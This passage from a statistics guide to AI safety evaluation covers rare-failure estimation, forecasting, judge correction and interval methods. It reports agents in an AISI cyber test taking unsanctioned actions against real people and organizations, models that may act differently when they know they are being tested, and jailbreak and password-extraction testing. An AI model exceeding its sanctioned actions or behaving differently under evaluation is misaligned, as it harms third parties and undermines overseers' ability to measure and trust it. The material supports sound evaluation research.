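Part of the increase could come from the switch to random sampling, but the share kept rising with more samples. Any false alarms by the judge would also accumulate over 10,000 tries, so some of these requests may never have produced a harmful answer.

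Running one wording many times gives little information about other wordings. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 with the riskiest paraphrase. Repeated runs are therefore best reserved for estimating the risk of particular requests.

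### Probabilities too small to sample directly

Even 10,000 runs of one request without a failure show only that its failure rate is below 0.03%. Angell and colleagues estimate lower rates with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample answers from the altered model, and have the judge decide which are harmful. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered model. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure.

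The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The paper also lists values as low as 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling could not check. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator often can't use it.

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into stages. If one input in ten reaches the first warning level, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million. The evaluator only has to estimate each stage's probability, which is near 10%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses stages of this size to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers.

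Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal activity of small models with one to four layers to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some existing methods found no triggering input for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Another avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was often more accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally, but the method that tended to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalized far more heavily. A safety audit may therefore be better served by an estimator with a known upward bias than by a more accurate one.

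### Forecasting the worst requests in deployment

An evaluator may test a thousand requests for a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to show up in a test that small. Their method starts from the *elicitation probability* of a request, the chance that one run of it produces the behaviour. Evaluators can measure this probability even when it is tiny, so they can tell which requests came closest to failure even when none failed.

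The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
3. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

A straight line on this scale means that the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Each step halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 requests would then fail one time in ten on the riskiest of 100,000 requests in deployment.

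Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They evaluated two of Anthropic's Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. That margin is still wide, since a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

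Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within an order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation. A model could give the same information in other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a keyword. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three quarters of the time.

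### When the forecast fails

The forecast assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, that the line stays straight beyond the test data, and that the test set includes the kinds of request that prove most dangerous in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not check it on deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating the true values would have cost too much.

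The assumption about kinds of request is the most fragile one. A kind that makes up one request in a thousand has a 74% chance of being absent from a test of 300 requests, but it will appear about a thousand times in a deployment of a million. If that kind is much riskier than the rest, a line fitted to the other requests gives no information about its risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this matters on real prompts. They took prompts with a toxicity label from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

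Their analysis also suggests why the errors can go in either direction. Random variation in the top ten scores usually makes the line too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were underestimates. Kinds of request missing from the test data make it too low, as does a tail that bends upward. An evaluator can't tell from the test data alone which effect will be larger.

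Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. On the WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and changed the model very little. But the training requires a large set of scored prompts, and they tested it only on new prompts of the same kinds as those used in training.

Angell and colleagues got a more favourable result. They used their importance-sampling estimates on 30% of the StrongREJECT paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the second group had a reworded version in the first. The test shows that the method can make predictions for new wordings, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

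### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

The uncertainty in a measured failure rate depends on whether runs are independent. In a safety evaluation published in August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The models had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 10 runs (8.2%) in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The 95% interval for that rate is about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent.

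The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that earlier ones had left behind. Most of the 19 recorded actions also belonged to one sustained line of activity. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs, the interval would be about 3.6% to 17.8%.

The overall rate also depends on how many runs each model got:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
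|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 |

With more runs of Mythos 5, the total would probably have been higher. If the 44 clean runs were independent, they give an upper bound of about 6.6%, but only on the average failure rate of the five models in the mix tested. Any one model could have a higher rate.

Still, these counts are more than enough to reject a claim that such behaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of runs under these conditions. Showing that a failure is common takes far fewer runs than showing that it is rare. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

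### Risks that more sampling cannot cover

An upper bound may not hold if people start using the model for tasks that the test items don't represent. Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a shift in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt and deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Sampling recent requests reduces this problem when use changes gradually, but it can't cover uses that haven't appeared yet.

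Attackers look for requests that work, then repeat and share them. In the password game, prompts that an algorithm had optimized against the model made up 0.32% of the set, but an attacker with the same algorithm could send only such prompts, which would make the average failure rate over ordinary requests irrelevant. An evaluator can search for these prompts directly, though Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss real ones because it covered the wrong prompts. A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on the failure rate like 3/n, because the attempts were not a random sample of what attackers will try.

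A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. If it is more careful in tests, 2,995 items without a failure bound only its failure rate in tests, and running 30,000 would tighten that bound without bounding the failure rate in real use. A model that takes the test for a fictional exercise might instead do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI could not establish when the agents in its 122 runs understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

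## Reducing the number of items with shared models, cheap scores and early stopping

The designs so far estimate each family from its own items, require a trusted score for every answer, and fix the number of items before testing starts. An evaluator can often save items or human labels by relaxing one of these requirements. They can use data from related families to improve each family's estimate, have a cheap judge score most of the answers, use older models' results to choose items, or stop testing once the result is clear.

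### Sharing information between families

A *hierarchical model* treats the true pass rates of related families as draws from one distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the results, then pulls each family's own pass rate towards the common average. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the rule used in survey statistics. Let τ² be the variance of the true rates across families and d the variance of one family's own estimate. Then

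**estimate = w × own pass rate + (1 − w) × common average, with w = τ²/(τ² + d)**

Suppose the judgement family, with its 60% pass rate, consists of many subtopics whose true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then τ² is 0.01, and d is about 0.24/n for a subtopic with n items, so w is n/(n + 24). The other subtopics are therefore worth 24 extra items with a pass rate of 60%. For two small subtopics, the calculation gives:

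| Subtopic | Passes | Own pass rate | Weight w | Combined estimate | Standard error alone | Standard error combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 0.25 | 66.9% | 17.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Legal advice | 12 of 24 | 50% | 0.50 | 55% | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |

To reach the same precision for medical advice without sharing, the evaluator would need 32 items instead of eight.

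The estimate is biased when a family is unlike the others. If the true pass rate for medical advice were 20%, the combined estimate from eight items would average 50%, and its 95% interval of plus or minus 17 points would almost always miss the true rate. With eight items, sharing information across families gives a smaller squared error on average unless the family's true rate is more than about 22 points from the common average. But the evaluator may be looking for families on which the model gives unusually bad advice, and sharing would make their pass rates look closer to average than they are.

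Strong assumptions can also decide the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulate two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The second model is 2.5 points better on the smallest task and equal on the others. An ordinary interval for the average difference includes zero, while their hierarchical model correctly favours the second model. However, they gave each model a prior worth 4,000 questions, centred on 50% for the first and 52.5% for the second, so their analysis assumed the second model's advantage before using any results.

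### HiBayES and recovering results from five runs

The UK AI Security Institute developed *HiBayES*, a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations, with software to fit it. The framework models the log-odds of success at several levels, such as domains, benchmarks and items. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each.

One of their examples has far more data than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and HiBayES estimated pass rates of 47% (44% to 49%) for coding and 84% (83% to 85%) for reasoning. The ordinary formula gives almost the same intervals. The ordinary error bars that Luettgau and colleagues describe as much narrower show one standard error, while the HiBayES bars show 95% intervals.

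They also treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with little data, because a model with only a handful of results has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other model's. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page describes the framework as reducing the data required but gives no figure for the reduction.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in which government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission used HiBayES. Two agents attempted hacking challenges from two benchmarks, with different prompts, tools and temperatures. The best-fitting statistical model grouped tasks by benchmark and pooled information across the two agents. Adding a level for domains made the fit slightly worse, possibly because two benchmarks provide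 little information about an extra level.

Fitting all the settings in one model helped separate their effects. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Higher temperatures lowered one agent's success rate, but changes to prompts and individual tools had no significant effect. In a separate analysis, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task but hardly changed between five and ten.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) measured how many runs a hierarchical model can save. They wanted to estimate results over 60 runs of each item from only five. An item with a true success probability of 95% has a 77% chance of passing all five runs but only a 5% chance of passing all 60. If it does pass all five, a direct estimate puts its success probability at 100% and predicts 60 passes in a row.

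Their method estimates how success probabilities are spread across the whole set of tasks, using one or more beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1). It then calculates the 60-run results from that spread. They compared the estimates with results from 80 recorded runs per task:

| Data | Tasks per set | Average error, direct estimate | Average error, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
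| Competition mathematics (Trace) | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics (Math) | 30 to 53 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level questions (GPQA) | 3,600 | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

The errors combine two measures, the chance of passing every run and the chance of passing at least once. For the chance of passing all 60 runs, estimates from 10 runs with the model were about as accurate as estimates from 30 without it.

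The method reduces the number of runs needed, but not the number of tasks. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, the intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. Direct estimates were also more accurate when each item was run at least as many times as the question specified, so running each item five times and counting how often all five pass is a better way to estimate the chance of five passes in a row.

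### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) scores every answer with a cheap judge and uses human labels on a random sample to correct the average. With N answers in total and n labelled ones,

**estimate = judge's average over all N answers + average of (human score − judge score) over the n labelled answers**

If the judge passes 62% of all answers, and its pass rate on the labelled answers is 2 points higher than the human pass rate, the corrected estimate is 60%. The correction removes the judge's bias whatever its cause, but it adds noise when the judge's scores often differ from the human labels.

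A tuned version limits this noise by giving the judge less influence when its scores are a poor guide:

**tuned estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average over the labelled answers)**

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, derive the variance for a fixed set of answers. With V for the variance of a human score and r for its correlation with the judge's score, it is V(1 − r²)(1/n − 1/N). A claim about new items also has to include the variance from drawing the N items, V/N, which brings the total to

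**variance = V(1 − r²)/n + Vr²/N**

Adding judge scores shrinks only the second term. With unlimited judge scores, each human label counts for as much as 1/(1 − r²) labels used alone. The table shows how many labels the judgement family needs in that case for a margin of plus or minus 3 points.

| Judge | r² | Labels, ordinary PPI | Labels, tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of good answers, rejects 95% of bad ones | 0.80 | 213 | 202 |
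| Accepts 90% of good answers, rejects 80% of bad ones | 0.50 | 596 | 514 |
| Accepts 70% of good answers, rejects 60% of bad ones | 0.09 | 1,450 | 934 |
| No judge | | 1,025 | 1,025 |

The second row uses the judge from the running example. The earlier correction for the judge's error rates needed at least 1,030 labels, because it used the labels only to measure how often the judge was wrong. PPI also uses them as direct evidence about the pass rate, so it needs half as many. If the judge scores only 5,000 answers, tuned PPI needs about 572 labels.

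With the weakest judge, ordinary PPI needs over 400 more labels than human labeling alone, and even tuned PPI reduces the number of labels by only 9%. Kawano and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 scored questions per type. They used earlier models' results on the same questions in place of a judge. With one earlier model's results, which had a correlation of about 0.3 with phi-4's, ordinary PPI raised the average error from 8.2 to 10.6 points, while tuned PPI lowered it to 8.0. The share of all earlier models that answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's results, and using it reduced the error to 7.4 points, as much as scoring 23% more questions would.

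Reducing the number of labels is hardest when evaluating the strongest AI models, because a judge may be no better at the task than the model it scores. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that using such a judge can save at most half the labels.

The items that people label also have to be a random sample. Companies often review the conversations that users complain about, and PPI can't correct the bias this creates. Kawano and colleagues showed this using PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by the users who took part in them. When they sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, the bias in the average stayed the same as the sample grew, and an increasing share of the 95% intervals missed the true value.

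### Many tasks and small reporting groups

When each task has only a few human labels, Emmenegger and colleagues use the other tasks to learn how to convert the judge's scores into predicted human scores. They then correct the result with the task's own labels. If the conversion doesn't suit the task, the estimate becomes less precise but stays approximately unbiased. Averaging the corrections across tasks would introduce bias, because the judge may score too high on one task and too low on another.

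They prove that in large samples this improves on tuned PPI only if the relation between judge and human scores is curved. For example, people might treat every answer that a judge scores from 1 to 6 as equally bad. Pass-or-fail judge scores can't have a curved relation to human scores, since a straight line always fits two points, so the evaluator should ask the judge for a graded score. Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to a study of whether 12 language models answered election questions differently depending on what they knew about the user. They report substantially narrower intervals when labels were scarce.

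Kawano and colleagues combine PPI with a hierarchical model for small reporting groups. They compute a tuned PPI estimate for each group, then pull it towards a prediction based on the group's average judge score instead of towards one common average.

| Method | phi-4's accuracy, average error | User satisfaction, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 points | 2.51 points |
| Tuned PPI | 7.4 points | 2.15 points |
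| Tuned PPI with a hierarchical model | 6.1 points | 1.53 points |
| The same, with groups nested in larger categories | 5.9 points | 1.72 points |

The satisfaction ratings come from PRISM and run from 1 to 100, with about 108 labels in each of 63 groups. Predictions of these ratings combine a judge's scores with facts about the conversation, such as response length. The best method in each column does as well as having 1.9 times as many labels for phi-4 and 2.7 times as many for satisfaction.

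The hierarchical model on its own barely reduced the error for phi-4, probably because the groups differed too much for a common average to predict any one of them well. Most of the gain came from the predictions for each group, which a judge can make well even when it scores single answers poorly. In PRISM, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the group averages. Nesting the groups in larger categories helped in one study and hurt in the other, so evaluators should compare the options on their data. Kawano and colleagues provide a cross-validation score for this that needs no extra labels.

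### Choosing a small informative subset

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, and often a steepness, s, that describes how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones:

chance of passing = 1/(1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

An item's information about ability is s² × p(1 − p), where s is the item's steepness and p is the model's chance of passing it. At a steepness of 1, an item the model passes half the time provides 0.25 units of information, while one it passes 95% of the time provides 0.0475. Results are noisiest near 50%, but the chance of passing also changes fastest there as ability rises. An evaluator can therefore use older models' results to estimate the items' difficulties, run a new model only on the most informative items, and predict its score on the full benchmark.

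This approach works less well as models improve, because items chosen for older models become easy for stronger ones. If a new model's ability is 3 units higher, it will pass 95% of the time on an item that the older model passed half the time, and the item will provide about four fifths less information. Different items may also be hard for the new model, in which case the old difficulties no longer predict its full score.

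Recent tests confirm the concern. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang and others, in which no subset method consistently beat the average of a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models used to build the predictor. They also cite 2026 work by Yauney and others, in which consistently ranking two models of similar accuracy in the right order required a subset so large that random sampling did about as well. Tironi and colleagues point to an exception, BayesAME (2026), which chooses items as results come in and beat random samples for stronger models.

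Older models' results are safer to use as predictions in prediction-powered inference (PPI) than to choose items. The evaluator runs the new model on a random subset of items and uses the older models' pass rates as the predictions. If different items are hard for the new model, PPI's correction removes the bias, and the evaluator loses only some precision.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

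A fixed sample size wastes items when the true difference is larger than expected. But checking the results along the way and stopping at the first significant one raises the false alarm rate, because an ordinary test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look. With five equally spaced looks, the overall rate is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. If testing could continue forever, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

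An *anytime-valid* test keeps the chance of rejecting a true claim at or below 5%, however often the evaluator checks the results. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim. The evaluator starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets some of it on each item's result. If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and reject the claim if the wealth has reached 20, without raising the error rate above 5%.

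For example, suppose a formatting family is supposed to fail at most 10% of the time. The evaluator multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after each failure and by 17/18 after each pass. At a failure rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 17/18, which equals 1. If the model fails 15% of the time, the wealth takes roughly 250 items to reach 20, and a fixed-size, one-sided test with 80% power needs about the same number. If the model fails 30% of the time, the betting test needs about 40 items, while the fixed test still uses 250.

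The saving depends on the size of the bets. Multipliers of 3 and 7/9 suit a failure rate of 30%. If the true rate were 15%, the wealth would tend to shrink, and the test would probably never reject the claim. Some methods avoid this by averaging over many bet sizes. As with a pilot, stopping early can also bias the estimate, in this case making the failure rate look too high.

### Which answers to label before a decision

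Zhou, Xie and Liu combine betting with prediction-powered inference (PPI) to decide whether an update made a model better, worse or about the same, within a chosen tolerance. Their method, SOLD, starts with a judge's estimates of how likely it is that only the new version is right, that only the old version is right, or that both or neither are right. It then selects one prompt at a time for a person to label and stops when the evidence supports one of the three conclusions. This keeps the chance of a wrong decision below a level set in advance.

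With a fixed budget, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate by labelling more often the prompts on which the judge is less certain, but it can be a bad choice for a test that stops early. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides each correction to the judge's score by the probability of labelling that prompt. If people rarely label the prompts on which the judge is confident, a single large error there would produce a very large correction. No bet may risk more than the test's current wealth, so the possibility of such an error keeps every bet small, even if none occurs.

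In one example, the judge assigns a 99% chance that only the new version answered the first prompt correctly. On the second prompt, it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only correct one. Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second, and the first prompt limits the bets about eleven times as much. SOLD avoids this by setting a minimum labelling rate for each prompt, in proportion to how far its result could fall below the judge's prediction.

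The methods in the table use the same bets and stopping rule and differ only in how they choose prompts and whether they use the judge. The figures show how many labels each method needs relative to SOLD.

| Method | Simulated updates | Updates tested on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Random prompts, with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half random | 1.64 | 1.82 |
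| Random prompts, without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Neyman allocation performed worse as the judge became more accurate. In one simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. Most of the reduction in labels comes from using the judge at all, so an evaluator who wants a simple design can use the judge, label randomly chosen prompts and lose little.

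Early stopping saves few labels when the true change is close to the tolerance. In simulations where the change equalled the tolerance, most runs labelled every prompt that needed a label before reaching a decision. An overconfident judge can also roughly double the number of labels needed, unless the method adjusts the judge's probabilities as labels arrive. SOLD's decisions apply to a fixed pool of prompts, so a claim about new prompts must also account for the choice of pool.

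### Formatting families and judgement families

Early stopping works best for task families that test formatting, because a program can score each answer immediately. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with a judge model doesn't help when the program's score is already exact, but earlier models' results on the same prompts can still make the estimate more precise.

A hierarchical model helps when the evaluator reports a pass rate for each constraint type. At the correlation of 0.06 estimated earlier for GPT-5 on IFEval, sharing information across types helps as much as adding about 16 prompts to the 22 or so in each type. The model doesn't change how much the number of types limits claims about new kinds of instruction.

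For judgement families, evaluators should use tuned PPI first, because human labels are usually the largest cost. If they also report many subtopics, a hierarchical model can use the judge's average score for each one. Subtopics where a failure would be serious should still get enough labels to be estimated from those labels alone.

Early stopping is less convenient when people do the scoring, but an anytime-valid test also works if they label in batches of 50 and the evaluator checks the results after each batch. The test saves fewer labels on open-ended answers. Labelers can skip items where two versions of a model give the same multiple-choice answer, but free-text answers are rarely identical. In the simulations, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels per decision when the versions agreed on 85% of prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when every answer differed.

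## Computing intervals and judging whether the sample was large enough

After the evaluation, the analyst has to compute an interval for each pass rate. The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for large samples with rates near 50% but fails for small samples and extreme rates. If a model passes 30 of 30 items, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 passes don't prove that the model never fails.

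### Wilson's interval

The usual interval goes wrong because it computes the standard error at the observed rate. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed computing it at each possible true rate instead. His interval contains every true rate θ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate p:

(p − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/n

Solving for θ gives the two ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

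**[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)**

When every item passes, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 30 items this is 30/33.84, or 88.6%.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 193 of 203 | 92.1% to 98.1% | 91.2% to 97.3% |
| 615 of 1,025 | 57.0% to 63.0% | 57.0% to 63.0% |

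The last two rows use the sample sizes planned earlier for a margin of plus or minus 3 points. The method makes no difference for the judgement family. For the formatting family, the lower limit is 3.9 points below the observed rate and the upper limit is 2.2 points above it.

Whether the sample was large enough depends on the decision. If a company requires a formatting pass rate of at least 90%, 193 passes in 203 items are enough to conclude that the model meets the requirement, but 19 passes in 20 are not, although both rates are about 95%.

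With small samples, the usual interval also misses the true rate far more than 5% of the time. Suppose the true formatting rate is 95% and the test has 30 items. About 21% of such tests have no failures, which gives the usual interval zero width. Overall, the usual interval contains the true rate in only 78% of tests, compared with 94% for Wilson's interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, with high pass rates and fewer than 50 items, the usual interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and in some cases only about 60%.

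Formatting tests often have this problem. *LatentMD* (2026), which tests whether models keep the boundaries of Markdown text intact, uses Wilson's interval because many of its failure rates are close to 0% or 100%. For 180 failures in 180 attempts, the interval runs from 97.9% to 100%.

### How often common intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several interval methods on small evaluations. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then measured each method's *coverage*, which is how often its intervals contained the true rate.

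Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, also fell short of 95% coverage. Wilson's interval performed well. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, was wider than necessary.

A simple Bayesian interval did as well as Wilson's. It starts by treating all pass rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s passes and f failures, the pass rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 30 passes and no failures, it runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

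Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations for grouped items and for comparisons between two models:

| Data | Problem with the usual interval | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent items | Too narrow | Wilson's interval or the simple Bayesian one |
| One model, grouped items | Too narrow, even after a standard correction for groups | Bayesian model in which each group has its own pass rate |
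| Two models, separate items | Too narrow | Draw a rate for each model from its beta distribution, subtract, and repeat |
| Two models, same items | Too narrow | Bayesian model that also estimates how strongly the models' results are correlated |

The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods because they draw the true rates from the distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumes, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested true rates drawn from other distributions and rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. When the assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

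They don't name a number of items above which the usual interval becomes safe, because that depends on the data. They recommend the better methods at every sample size, since these take at most a fraction of a second and do no worse on large samples.

### Resampling whole groups

Wilson's interval assumes independent items. When items are related or the model attempts each one several times, the analyst can use a bootstrap that resamples whole groups:

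1. Choose the group. For repeated runs of otherwise unrelated items, it is the item. For prompts that share a constraint type, template or source document, it is the type, template or document.
2. Draw as many groups as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the results from each group together.
3. Compute the pass rate of this new sample.
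4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the pass rates is the interval.

For the earlier formatting design with 44 constraint types and eight prompts per type, this should give a margin of about 3.0 points if the correlation within a type is 0.1. Resampling the 352 prompts separately would give about 2.3 points.

The difference can be much larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests models in strategic games, with repeated trials that share a prompt and a game history. Resampling whole groups of trials produced intervals for single models that were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. The interval for the estimate that pooled all models was 7.6 times as wide.

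Which groups to resample depends on what the analyst wants to generalize to. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) evaluate AI agents on 15 mobile apps. Each app has several task templates, each template has many starting configurations, and the agent attempts each configuration more than once. The researchers resample within each app but do not resample the apps themselves, because they chose the apps deliberately and make no claim about others. An analyst who wanted to generalize to new apps would have to resample the apps too.

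Group resampling is unreliable when there are few groups. With five groups, it underestimates the variance of the average by a fifth. It also gives an interval of zero width when every prompt passes, because every new sample then has a pass rate of 100%. The analyst can instead put the effective sample size into Wilson's formula. If all 352 prompts pass and the analyst assumes a correlation of 0.1, the effective size is 207 and the lower limit is 98.2%.

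### An interval for the overall score

If the families have separate items, the standard error of the overall score is

√(sum of weight² × standard error² over all families).

With 308 formatting items, 692 judgement items and equal weights for the two families, the standard error is 1.12 points, so an overall score of 77.5% has a 95% interval from about 75.3% to 79.7%. With group resampling, the analyst repeatedly resamples each family separately, applies the weights to the new pass rates, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

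This formula breaks down when a family has no failures, because that family then adds nothing to the standard error. The analyst can instead use the distances from each pass rate to its Wilson limits. Suppose a small test produces 30 passes in 30 formatting items and 18 in 30 judgement items, for an overall score of 80%. Wilson's lower limits are 11.4 and 17.7 points below the two pass rates, so the lower limit of the overall score is

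80 − √(0.5² × 11.4² + 0.5² × 17.7²) = 69.5%.

The same calculation with the upper limits gives 87.7%. The usual interval would run from 71.2% to 88.8%.

### Three completions in ten attempts, then six

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10.

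Wilson's intervals are about 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second. They overlap widely, but the difference could still be significant, so the analyst should test it directly. Fisher's exact test treats the total of nine completions in 20 attempts as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as three and six. This probability, called the *p-value*, is 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With the first checkpoint still at three completions, the second would have needed nine to reach significance.

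With ten attempts per checkpoint, the minimum detectable difference is about 59 percentage points. Detecting an improvement from 30% to 60% would take about 40 attempts each. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is somewhat conservative, but a less conservative test would not make this difference significant.

Ten attempts are nevertheless enough to show that the capability exists. No model completes a 32-step attack by luck, so one completion would have been enough, provided that someone checked that it was genuine. The success rate matters less to an attacker who can try again. At a success rate of 11%, the bottom of the first interval, an attacker has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

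Failures are much weaker evidence. The first checkpoint never completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", while the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, its result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

All these intervals describe repeated attempts at a single simulated network, so they don't include variation between networks. AISI's simulations also lack active defenders. AISI concludes only that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network.

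### Showing that two models are about equally good

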